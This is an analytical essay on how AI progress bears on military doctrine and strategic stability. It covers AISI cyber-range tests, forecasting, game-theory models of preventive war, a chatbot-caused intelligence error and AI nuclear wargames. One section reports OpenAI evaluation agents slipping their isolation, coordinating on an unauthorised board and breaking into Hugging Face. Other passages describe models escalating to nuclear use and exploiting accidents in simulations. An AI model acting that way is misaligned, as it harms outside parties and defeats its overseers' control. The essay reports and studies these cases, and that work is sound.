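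The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Mythos Preview also failed on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes the computers that run industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that within weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. An official who had written a rule in April assuming that AI could not complete Cooling Tower would soon have had to rewrite it.

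AISI then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, without planting a way in. An attacker had to recover the scrambled password of an administrator in a fictional company's research division. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* lists 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

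This was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping attackers. Automated software protected the network, but no security staff were watching it. The engineers had disabled one Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation, and a badly configured router let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into. But a human guide, better supporting software or a larger budget might have improved the results, so the models may also be more capable than they looked. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

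Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped AISI with the design, was more cautious. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports his warning that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

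Test results also depend heavily on the choice of target. The security company Irregular also examined GPT-6 Astra in September, and its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), concluded that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Less than three months later, AISI reported that the same model had taken over a network that AISI called hardened. Both can be right, because the two organisations used different targets. But a minister who read only one report could have formed the opposite impression from a colleague who read only the other.

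Tests give little advance notice of security effects. AISI spent five months designing and building the Zero Energy test, and two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it. OpenAI had already released one of them, GPT-6 Astra, so the public learned that it could do this about three months after its release. AISI had not expected this result so soon. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian report on the announcement, says that progress in 2026 exceeded the institute's forecasts even though the institute kept raising them.

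### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into a company outside the test, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, reported in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation was scored.

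The break-in provides some of the evidence missing from the tests, because the victim was a real company. It is still weak evidence about defended military networks, and it involved neither combat nor a change in how states treat each other.

For doctrine, the timing of the attack matters more than the technique. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI therefore could not have given Hugging Face a reliable explanation until a week after the attack ended.

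If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, American officials could have denied ordering the attack but could not have explained it, and both governments would have needed a way to avoid retaliating that week. The new US-China incident channel could help once the two governments agree on what counts as an incident.

### How good the forecasts have been

Forecasts could make up for late tests if they were reliable. Planners might use AISI's published estimates of the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

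Over two years, that revision raises the projected growth in length from a factor of 8, with a doubling every 8 months, to a factor of about 34, with a doubling every 4.7 months. A planner who relied on the November estimate would have prepared for less than a quarter of the growth implied by the February estimate. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could no longer use them to measure how much further the model's abilities went.

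Predictions about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The institute uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

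Others expect far more powerful AI much sooner. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said in October that superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. Defense One's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (19 November 2026) reported that experts said it might arrive as soon as next year.

The recent record favours people who expected fast progress. The institute's own *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) found that benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with results over 18 months:

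- Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.
- Todd himself forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was 94% by September.
- In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result.

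Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they promised something within six months, a reader who expected it in six to eighteen months would have done well.

Todd sat on the institute's forecasting panel and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has some interest in this conclusion. Most of the questions he scored were also about benchmarks, and forecasters who underestimated progress on those are not necessarily underestimating progress towards AGI. Some of the forecasters who predicted the earliest dates have since moved them later. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted superintelligence in 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that eight months later the group's new model predicted it for 2034. Todd cites a more recent estimate that events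 have moved 70–90% as fast as in the original scenario.

Forecasters did better on effects than on capabilities. Most of those Todd examined correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on economic output or employment by now. If military effects follow the same pattern, governments may have more time than the test scores suggest. Cyberattacks could be an exception, as Narayanan and Kapoor conceded.

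Most decisions about doctrine should also rest on the chance that AGI arrives early rather than on the median date. A forecaster whose median is 2050 may still see a 10% chance of AGI by 2031, and a government that needs five years to prepare should plan around that 10% chance.

### Why good capability forecasts leave stability uncertain

A government could predict AI's abilities perfectly and still not know whether they would make war more likely. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security officials and scientists for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, and found nobody who was confident of predicting the future or knowing the best course of action. OpenAI sells the technology, and the paper gives AI laboratories a large part in reducing the uncertainty, but the paper's account of what remains unknown is useful whoever does the research.

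The paper examines whether AI's benefits will grow gradually as developers add computing power, or jump once they pass some threshold. It considers a country that can't catch up with the leader in AI and must choose between attacking the leader's AI projects and waiting. If the benefits grow gradually, the weaker country would lose more than it gained by attacking. If they jump, it may prefer war now to being dominated later.

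A simplified version of this choice shows how much depends on judgement. Let *p* be the chance that the leader gains decisive power, *D* the weaker country's loss if that happens, and *W* its expected loss from attacking first. If an attack would certainly stop the leader, attacking is better when *p* × *D* is greater than *W*. With invented values of 100 for *D* and 40 for *W*, that means when *p* is above 0.4. Suppose two intelligence agencies read the Zero Energy results, and one puts *p* at 0.3 and the other at 0.5. The first would advise waiting and the second would advise an attack, even though they agree about what the models did.

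Capabilities that improve smoothly can also have sudden military effects. Pruet and colleagues give the example of planning. An army that can think ten moves ahead can set a trap, such as an open supply route, that an enemy thinking only eight moves ahead won't recognise. If the trap takes nine moves to close, improving from seven moves to eight would not help the enemy avoid it, but improving from eight to nine would. A test that measured only how many moves ahead the enemy could think would show the two improvements as equal.

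How far a capability spreads matters as much as what it can do. If reaching an important threshold takes far more computing power than anyone has yet used, Pruet and colleagues expect only the United States and perhaps China to reach it, which could make other countries' forces irrelevant. If it takes little computing power, small groups might develop destabilising weapons. Doctrine for the first situation would consist largely of threats and assurances between two governments. These would be of little use in the second, where a country would need defences that work against attackers it can't identify.

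The evidence on how fast AI spreads is incomplete. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leading models at cyber tasks by less than in 2025, when the gap was 6 to 10 months. It could not tell whether open-weight models would also match the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

People who agree on when superintelligence will arrive may still want opposite policies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. The paper uses "doctrine" to mean a set of expectations about AI rather than a state's military principles, so the table uses "outlook" instead.

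| Outlook | Pace of AI | Control of superintelligence | Effect on rivalry between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Superintelligence may arrive within years | Its operators keep control | The first to build it can overpower everyone else |
| Extinction | Much the same | People lose control | Every state loses, including the first to build it |
| Replacement | Slower, with no radically new powers | People keep running the economy or owning it | No state gains a weapon that defeats all others |

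Suppose two advisers are both certain that superintelligence will arrive in 2029. The one who expects dominance might tell the president to build it first, or to threaten any rival who tries. The one who expects extinction would want every country to stop, including the United States. A better forecast of the date would not settle their argument, because they disagree about whether superintelligence can be controlled. The Hugging Face break-in is more relevant, since OpenAI failed to keep its agents isolated. But a company that loses control of today's agents for a few days might still learn to control later ones. Amadori and colleagues note that many experts hedge between the outlooks, and a government probably should too.

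Evidence about a rival will be poorer still. Pruet and colleagues point out that AI may let scientists make important discoveries inside a data centre, where outsiders would see almost nothing. AISI could examine GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI gave it access, but nobody outside China can count on similar access to a secret Chinese military model.

### The pace of AI and the pace of defence

Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos argue that defence planners have relied on a country developing its weapons about as fast as science gives opponents new ways to defeat them. They expect AI to make these two rates diverge, and test this by asking what an analyst would have predicted ten or fifteen years ago.

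In a regular competition to predict the shapes of proteins, accuracy on the hardest ones rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. At that pace, scientists would not have matched the accuracy of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, until the 2070s. Researchers were finding about 2,500 new stable inorganic compounds a year, so the nearly 400,000 that an AI system identified would have taken them 160 years.

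Generous and colleagues chose these cases because AI had succeeded in them, so the cases may exaggerate how likely forecasts based on past research are to be too slow. Even after a computer predicts that a compound is stable, someone still has to make the material, test it and set up a factory before it can improve tank armour. As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority.

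The OpenAI paper, which shares an author with the Los Alamos paper, applies the same reasoning to submarines. In its scenario, AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040, the sensors would be as good as those otherwise expected in 2130. That is about fifty years ahead of the science that designers would have expected at the end of the Columbia class's service life. In 2040, the last of the twelve submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. The United States relies on these submarines to survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, so an enemy who could find them might be more tempted to strike first.

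The tenfold figure is an assumption, not an estimate. An enemy would also have to manufacture the sensors, spread them across oceans and trust them to find every submarine at once. Those steps would take years, and other countries might notice some of them, whereas an attack through software would give much less warning.

The table compares how long it takes to gather evidence with how long it takes to respond.

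| Task | Time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Find and fix a flaw in an exposed computer system | Hours, if organisations follow NCSC advice | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Build a harder cyber test | Five months | The Jakarta Post |
| Agree on one US-China sentence about nuclear decisions | More than a year | Sullivan |
| Make a modest change to a nuclear warhead | Typically ten years | Generous and colleagues |
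| Build the first Columbia-class submarine | Eleven years, from 2020 to 2031 | Generous and colleagues |

AISI reported the first success on a weakly defended network and, about eight months later, repeated success on a hardened one. A ten-year warhead programme lasts about fifteen times as long. Pruet and colleagues argue that it no longer matters much whether far more capable AI is two years away or ten, because both are short compared with the time institutions need to change. That is true for submarines and warheads but not for software, because an organisation could replace nearly every system it owns in the extra eight years.

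### Which parts of doctrine can wait for evidence

A government can safely wait for good evidence if the time until that evidence arrives, plus the time needed to act on it, is less than the time until the harm occurs. Nobody knows when the harm will occur, but governments can often estimate the other two times well enough to guide a decision.

Detailed rules for using an AI system can usually wait until the system is ready for trials. An air force can test how long an officer needs to check an AI-selected target by planting errors in practice files and counting how many the officer catches in one minute and in five. It would have an answer within weeks and could change its rule on checking time by order. It needs some rule before the system enters service, but it can pick a cautious one and relax it if the trials go well.

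The two governments need procedures for incidents before the security effects are clear, because the first good evidence of those effects may be an incident. Besides knowing whom to call, they need to agree on what technical records to share and how long to hold off on responding while a company investigates. A week is a reasonable minimum, since OpenAI took that long to identify its own agents.

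A government that waited to modify its nuclear warheads until a rival had shown it could defeat them would probably spend ten years with a weaker deterrent. Governments therefore need to set out early in their doctrine how much of that risk they will accept, because that decision determines what engineers begin building now. Some precautions are much faster. A navy can change its patrol routes in weeks, and a president can order the fail-safe review that Kissinger and his co-authors proposed.

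Public threats against a rival's superintelligence project are the hardest case. Tests can show that a model does more of its developer's research, but not whether Beijing would back down if Washington threatened to sabotage a Chinese project, so *e* may never arrive. But the announcement itself has a short *a*, because a president can make it in a day. That favours delaying the threat, unless AI's benefits jump so suddenly that a rival would have no time to absorb the warning. Supporters of MAIM think this could happen, and no test so far can rule it out. A government that delays the threat would still have to start the intelligence work now, because recruiting sources inside a rival's laboratories can take years.

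## Does hesitation lower or raise the risk of conflict?

Whether waiting for better evidence makes war more likely depends on what a government postpones. Hesitation can mean postponing rules for AI that its forces already use, public threats to rivals, or the deployment of AI itself. Postponing rules for systems in use mostly raises the risk of conflict, postponing threats often lowers it, and postponing deployment can do either.

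The table sets out the main ways in which delay could matter, with the evidence that would support each one.

| What delay might do | Effect on risk | What we would see if it were true |
|---|---|---|
| Leave rivals to guess what an AI system's actions mean | Raises it | Officials mistake malfunctions for orders, but less often when the two sides have exchanged rules |
| Let forces use AI without agreed checks | Raises it | Investigators trace close calls to AI output that nobody had to verify |
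| Leave a rival afraid of a sudden lead | Raises it | Leaders plan attacks because of what they expect next year, and drop the plans after assurances |
| Give rivals fewer documents to arm against | Lowers it | Rivals raise budgets or alert levels after a new doctrine appears, and cite it as the reason |
| Spare leaders from rash threats | Lowers it | Leaders who have made no public threat find it easier to back down |
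| Give forces time to learn | Lowers it | Units that train with AI for longer before relying on it make fewer serious errors |

Several of these claims could be true at once. Governments hide their close calls, and archives usually open decades later, so most of the direct evidence is missing. Researchers have some theory, one well-reported incident and a growing number of simulated crises to work from.

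### Why a state might attack before a rival pulls ahead

The theory is clearest about how fear of a sudden lead can contribute to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers was that a state growing stronger can't commit to being generous later. Robert Powell developed this point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showing that large, rapid shifts in power can make a peaceful bargain impossible.

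An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Two states share a prize, such as control of a disputed sea, that is worth 1 in each of two periods. A war now would settle who holds the prize in both periods and reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. The rising state would win a war today with probability 0.4 and the established state with probability 0.6, so the established state's expected payoff from fighting now is 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1.

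If the states stay at peace, the established state can get at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period, the rising state will offer only what the established state could win by fighting then.

- If the rising state's chance of winning grows to 0.7, the established state could expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from a later war. Peace is worth up to 1.2 in total, which is better than fighting now.
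- If the rising state's chance grows to 0.9, a later war would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. Peace is worth at most 1.0, so the established state attacks.

Both states would prefer a guaranteed bargain to the war in the second case, because fighting wastes 0.2 between them. The rising state could promise to share next year, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was stronger.

Now suppose the established state assigns probability *q* to its rival's chance jumping to 0.9, and otherwise expects no change. With no change, peace is worth up to 1.5, with 1 now and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 later. The expected value of peace is therefore 1.0 × *q* + 1.5 × (1 − *q*), which is at least 1.1 when *q* is at most 0.8.

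That limit assumes the rising state would concede everything in dispute today to avoid a war. The more the established state fears a sudden jump in the rising state's power, the larger the concession it needs now to forgo war.

| Belief in the jump (*q*) | Share the established state needs today |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 |

A state that expects to jump can give up this much today because it will take everything next year. A state that knows it isn't about to jump won't give up more than 0.8 today, because it would get 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war now and expects only 0.5 next year in peace. If its rival wrongly suspects a breakthrough, peace fails once *q* passes 0.4. It can therefore be harder to prevent war through concessions when the rival's fear is mistaken than when it is justified.

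Doctrine could raise or lower *q*, Beijing's estimate of the chance of a decisive American breakthrough. Suppose *q* starts at 0.9. If Washington adopted limits on automated AI research and let inspectors check them, Beijing might lower its estimate to 0.5. Suppose instead that *q* starts at 0.3, and Washington publishes a doctrine stating that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest. Chinese planners might take this as expert testimony and raise their estimate to 0.9. If Washington published nothing, Beijing would rely on its intelligence agencies, which might guess too high or too low.

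A government can also reduce the danger without changing anyone's beliefs about the pace of AI. If better-protected forces limited the rising state's later chance of winning to 0.7, the established state would prefer peace even if it were certain the shift was coming. This is the best theoretical argument for the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend.

The example exaggerates the temptation to fight a nuclear power. If each side lost 0.3 from war instead of 0.1, the established state would get 0.9 from fighting and up to 1.0 from peace, so it wouldn't attack even if it were sure of the jump. Each side would lose far more than that in a nuclear war. The logic is more worrying for covert sabotage, because the attacker expects to lose little and the conflict may escalate.

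### When more information adds to the danger

Inspections help in that example because they calm a fearful rival. But *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI and finds that danger rises as the teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. In the model, each team has some level of skill and chooses how much care to take. The team with the highest skill minus care wins, and its level of care is the probability that its AI is safe.

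An example with two teams, again using invented numbers, shows why. Each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A team values its own safe success at 1, its rival's safe success at 0.5 and a disaster at 0.

If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, both take full care, and each has an expected value of 0.75. A team that cut its care to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 60%, but a win would then carry a 10% chance of disaster. Its expected value would fall to about 0.74, so it takes full care.

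If both teams know both skill levels, the one behind can calculate how much care it must give up to win. A leader ahead by 0.1 can take a care level of only 0.2, because at any higher level its rival would gain by cutting care and overtaking it. The leader then wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.5 or more would allow full care. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is about 42%, even if the teams settle on the safest stable outcome.

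Real teams know something about their own skill, so the completely ignorant case is unrealistic. The model also covers AI accidents, not war, and it has no government that could make both teams slow down. It still gives a reason to separate two kinds of disclosure. If American officials tell Beijing who may authorise an AI cyberattack, they reveal nothing about who is ahead. Letting inspectors measure American laboratories' progress might calm fears of a sudden jump, but it might also show a Chinese laboratory that it is only slightly behind. Inspections would be safer if both countries had already accepted limits on what their laboratories may do.

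### The Chinese ship in spring 2026

The best public evidence about using AI without agreed checks comes from a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). It describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

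According to CNN's sources, as summarised by Ynetnews, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined public material with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it, and found the error.

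CNN relied on four unnamed sources. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, all four described the move towards an interception, but only two said armed personnel were preparing to board. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial or a government chatbot. The Pentagon didn't reply to CNN. A defence official, who neither confirmed nor denied the story, later told The Daily Beast for *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification".

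One source said the report "almost started a war". That is a judgement about what China would have done, and an earlier case suggests treating it with caution. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none of the chemicals. China was furious, but there was no fighting. However, China had agreed to that inspection, and its navy was much weaker then. Armed Americans boarding a Chinese ship without warning during another war would have been more dangerous.

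The *Yinhe* case also shows that officials can misidentify a Chinese cargo without using a chatbot. In 2026, AI sped up the process and made a weak finding look like a normal report, so readers had no obvious reason to ask where the conclusion came from.

Better employment doctrine would probably have caught the error sooner. Ynetnews reports that American officials told CNN there is no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before staff use it in operations. It could have helped to require analysts to label any conclusion that came from AI, and to require someone to compare it with the original documents before forces move. Officials eventually found the mistake by looking closely, so such rules might have led them to it before the aircraft took off. The rules would not have guaranteed this, since an analyst under pressure can forget a label.

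Slower adoption would have prevented this error if it had kept the chatbot away from the analyst. The incident came within months of the Pentagon's January order to spread AI quickly, but nobody has shown that the order caused it. If the chatbot was commercial, the analyst might have used it even under a slower official programme. Veteran intelligence officials also described pressure to produce reports quickly, and worried that younger analysts trust these tools too easily. A delay would help with those problems only if the forces spent the time on training.

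The case supports writing rules early for AI that forces already use. It does not similarly support making early threats or promises to China, because the mistake happened inside the American chain of command. Chinese officials could not have learned from public American doctrine that the boarding party was acting on a false report. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September might have helped the two sides talk after a boarding, but it would not have corrected the report.

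### Why the early stage of adoption is the riskiest

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, offers an explanation for why such errors tend to come early. He expects people's trust in a military technology to pass through three stages:

1. People expect too much of the technology and stop looking for its mistakes, a habit called automation bias.
2. Accidents and disappointments make people trust it less than it deserves, even as it improves.
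3. Experience brings their expectations into line with its real performance.

Horowitz considers the first stage the most dangerous for strategic stability. In experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than people who had none. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 1983, by contrast, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that his computers were wrong when they warned of an American missile attack, and he reported a malfunction. Horowitz worries that a future officer with a more impressive system might not doubt it.

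Horowitz also takes the second stage seriously. Leading Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muskets to repeating rifles that already worked, and this preference probably hurt their army. A force that abandoned AI after one scandal could similarly lose a tool that might expose a false alarm.

Forces most need rules for checking AI in the first stage, when the officers writing those rules are also most likely to overrate the technology. Early doctrine should therefore focus on who must check what, without assuming how well the systems will perform. A rule that someone must look at the original manifest is useful whether the chatbot is right 80% or 99% of the time.

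In Horowitz's argument about nuclear forces, whether a government thinks its weapons would survive a first strike matters more than AI itself. A government that feels secure has little reason to automate warning or launch, but one that fears losing its missiles within minutes, as North Korea or Pakistan might, has more reason to take the risk. Autocrats may also like automation because they distrust their soldiers. If the United States advertised in its doctrine that its AI could find every mobile launcher, a nervous rival might let machines or junior officers launch faster. Staying silent about such a capability, or offering an assurance about its use, would be safer than boasting about it.

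Horowitz also gives good reasons to doubt the worst predictions. Military organisations want systems that work, and leaders want to keep control over nuclear weapons. An attacker could destroy a rival's mobile missiles only by tracking them all at once and hitting them before they moved. AI might even give leaders more time to think by recognising a missile launch sooner. Horowitz concedes that there is too little evidence to settle the question, so his stages are a framework rather than a measured pattern.

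He does not think slower technical progress is always safer. AI that improved very quickly might become reliable before anyone had relied on it for long, and armed forces might not deploy AI that improved very slowly. The danger is greatest at a pace in between, when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system whose faults engineers haven't fixed. The Chinese ship case fits that description, if CNN's sources are right.

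Like Lamberth and Scharre, Horowitz supports an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems. A state has trouble proving that a software failure was an accident, and its rival can't see how much of a machine's action was autonomous. He expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime, which is a reason to negotiate it before a crisis.

### Simulated crises with AI players

Researchers can't start a real crisis to test these ideas, so some have asked AI models to act as leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other. All three companies have since released more capable models. Each turn, both players simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally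 the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No player chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. Payne counted 268 nuclear moves where he could see the opponent's response, and the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them.

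GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. This result supports Kissinger's proposal that rivals lengthen decision time, and it is a reason to be careful with threats that expire on a fixed date. However, Payne used different scenarios for the games with deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

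Accidents affected 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times when an accident turned a lesser nuclear attack or threat into an all-out attack. Players sometimes planned to exploit the impression their own accidents had made. An incident agreement would have to address this, because a state that benefits from looking reckless has a reason not to explain its accidents.

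In every game about a shift in power, the models' reasoning was that they should act before their chance passed. That reasoning at least partly repeated their instructions, which said the opportunity "may not come again", so it supports Fearon and Powell less than it appears to.

Payne also found that believable threats didn't reliably keep the peace. Two copies of Claude regarded each other as highly credible and went nuclear by the fourth turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. He ran only one game of each kind, but the contrast suggests that clear doctrine can steady a rivalry or speed up a war, depending on what each side has made clear.

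*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models as advisers with standalone multiple-choice questions. Experts at CSIS wrote 151 scenarios, and the team varied the country receiving advice and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. They recommended an actual strike in fewer than 2%. They were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same prompt agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

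The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues warn that this difference may not be bias, since some countries do threaten early nuclear use. In a small follow-up sample, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Published doctrine can therefore appear in AI advice, including advice to a rival's staff. This modestly supports publishing clear limits, although the follow-up didn't test whether the policy changed the models' choices.

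The two studies differ widely on how readily models use nuclear weapons, probably because their designs differ. Payne's models had to win a contest over many turns, while those tested by Jensen and colleagues answered one question, with no opponent and no option such as consulting an ally or asking for more information. Neither study measured what human leaders would do in the same situation. Both are better evidence about the risk of relying on AI advice than about when governments should settle doctrine.

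### What human players did

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts with older AI models in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China that included no nuclear options. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. If that holds for newer models, a government that uses AI advice in crisis planning before setting rules for it may unintentionally shift its decisions towards force.

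*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, describes a larger wargame that is more directly relevant to hesitation. In it, 580 players led an imaginary nuclear-armed state during a crisis. Some learned that their own nuclear command network had a cyber weakness, some learned that they had a way into their rival's network, some learned both and some learned neither.

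In the wargame, players who feared for their own network did not rush to use nuclear weapons. The more serious dangers were less direct. Players who were confident they could disable the rival's network planned more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces, and players with a weak network were inclined to automate launch decisions or hand them to lower commanders. The game concerned cyber weapons rather than AI, and its players faced no real deaths. But its results fit Horowitz's view that overconfidence is more dangerous than doubt, and they count against the claim that uncertainty by itself pushes leaders into war.

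None of these studies varied the timing of doctrine. A defence ministry could test this fairly cheaply by running the same crisis wargame with two sets of teams. Before play begins, only one set would exchange written rules on human control, accidents and AI in nuclear warning. Halfway through, a drone would malfunction and sink a patrol boat. The organisers could then compare how often each set retaliated, how long they waited first, and whether the teams with written rules were more likely to believe the sinking was an accident.

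## What nuclear, air and cyber doctrine show about early and late choices

Until a ministry runs such an experiment, the nearest substitute is the record of earlier technologies, which advocates and critics of early doctrine both cite, though its details fit neither argument neatly. Kissinger and Allison cited nuclear arms control as evidence that rivals can restrain a dangerous technology, and "Superintelligence Strategy" modelled MAIM on nuclear deterrence. Critics can point to the air forces that entered the Second World War with a confident theory of bombing that was badly wrong.

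The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting nuclear arsenals nearly 27 years after Hiroshima. The table shows what American officials knew at each step and whether doctrine came before or after the weapons and crises it dealt with.

| Date | Step | What was known about the weapons | Did doctrine lead or follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | First theory of nuclear deterrence, and a US plan for international control | One test and two bombings. Only the United States had the bomb, and only aircraft could carry it far | Theory led, but the government had no settled doctrine |
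| 1954 | Massive retaliation | Both sides had tested thermonuclear weapons, but few Soviet bombers could reach the United States | It followed the bomb and the Korean War, and led the shaping of forces |
| 1957 | Kissinger's book on limited nuclear war | Short-range nuclear weapons were already in Europe, but nobody had used one in battle | Theory followed the weapons |
| 1961 | Flexible response | Both sides were building long-range missiles | It followed a decade of crises |
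| 1962–63 | Cuban missile crisis and hotline | Americans did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons | New procedures followed the crisis |
| 1972 | First limits on missiles and missile defences | The arsenals were roughly equal, and satellites could count launchers | Limits followed the build-up |

### From Hiroshima to massive retaliation

Scholars worked out the main idea of nuclear deterrence within months of Hiroshima. Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946) had a draft of *The Absolute Weapon* ready by 15 February 1946. In his chapter, *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) argued that the military had existed mainly to win wars but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". He reasoned that retaliation would do so much damage to an attacker that even victory would not be worth it. Retaliation did not have to be certain, as long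 as the attacker thought there was a good chance of it. America's first task was therefore to make sure it could still strike back after a surprise attack.

Brodie had little evidence. He thought rockets with a range of thousands of miles were still far off, and nobody had built a hydrogen bomb. But his argument depended on only three claims, all of which proved correct: one bomb could destroy a city, no good defence was in sight, and the American monopoly would be short. Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie at the Beginning* (2014) acknowledges that he made some wrong predictions but says that, on the whole, nobody was more prescient about the nuclear future.

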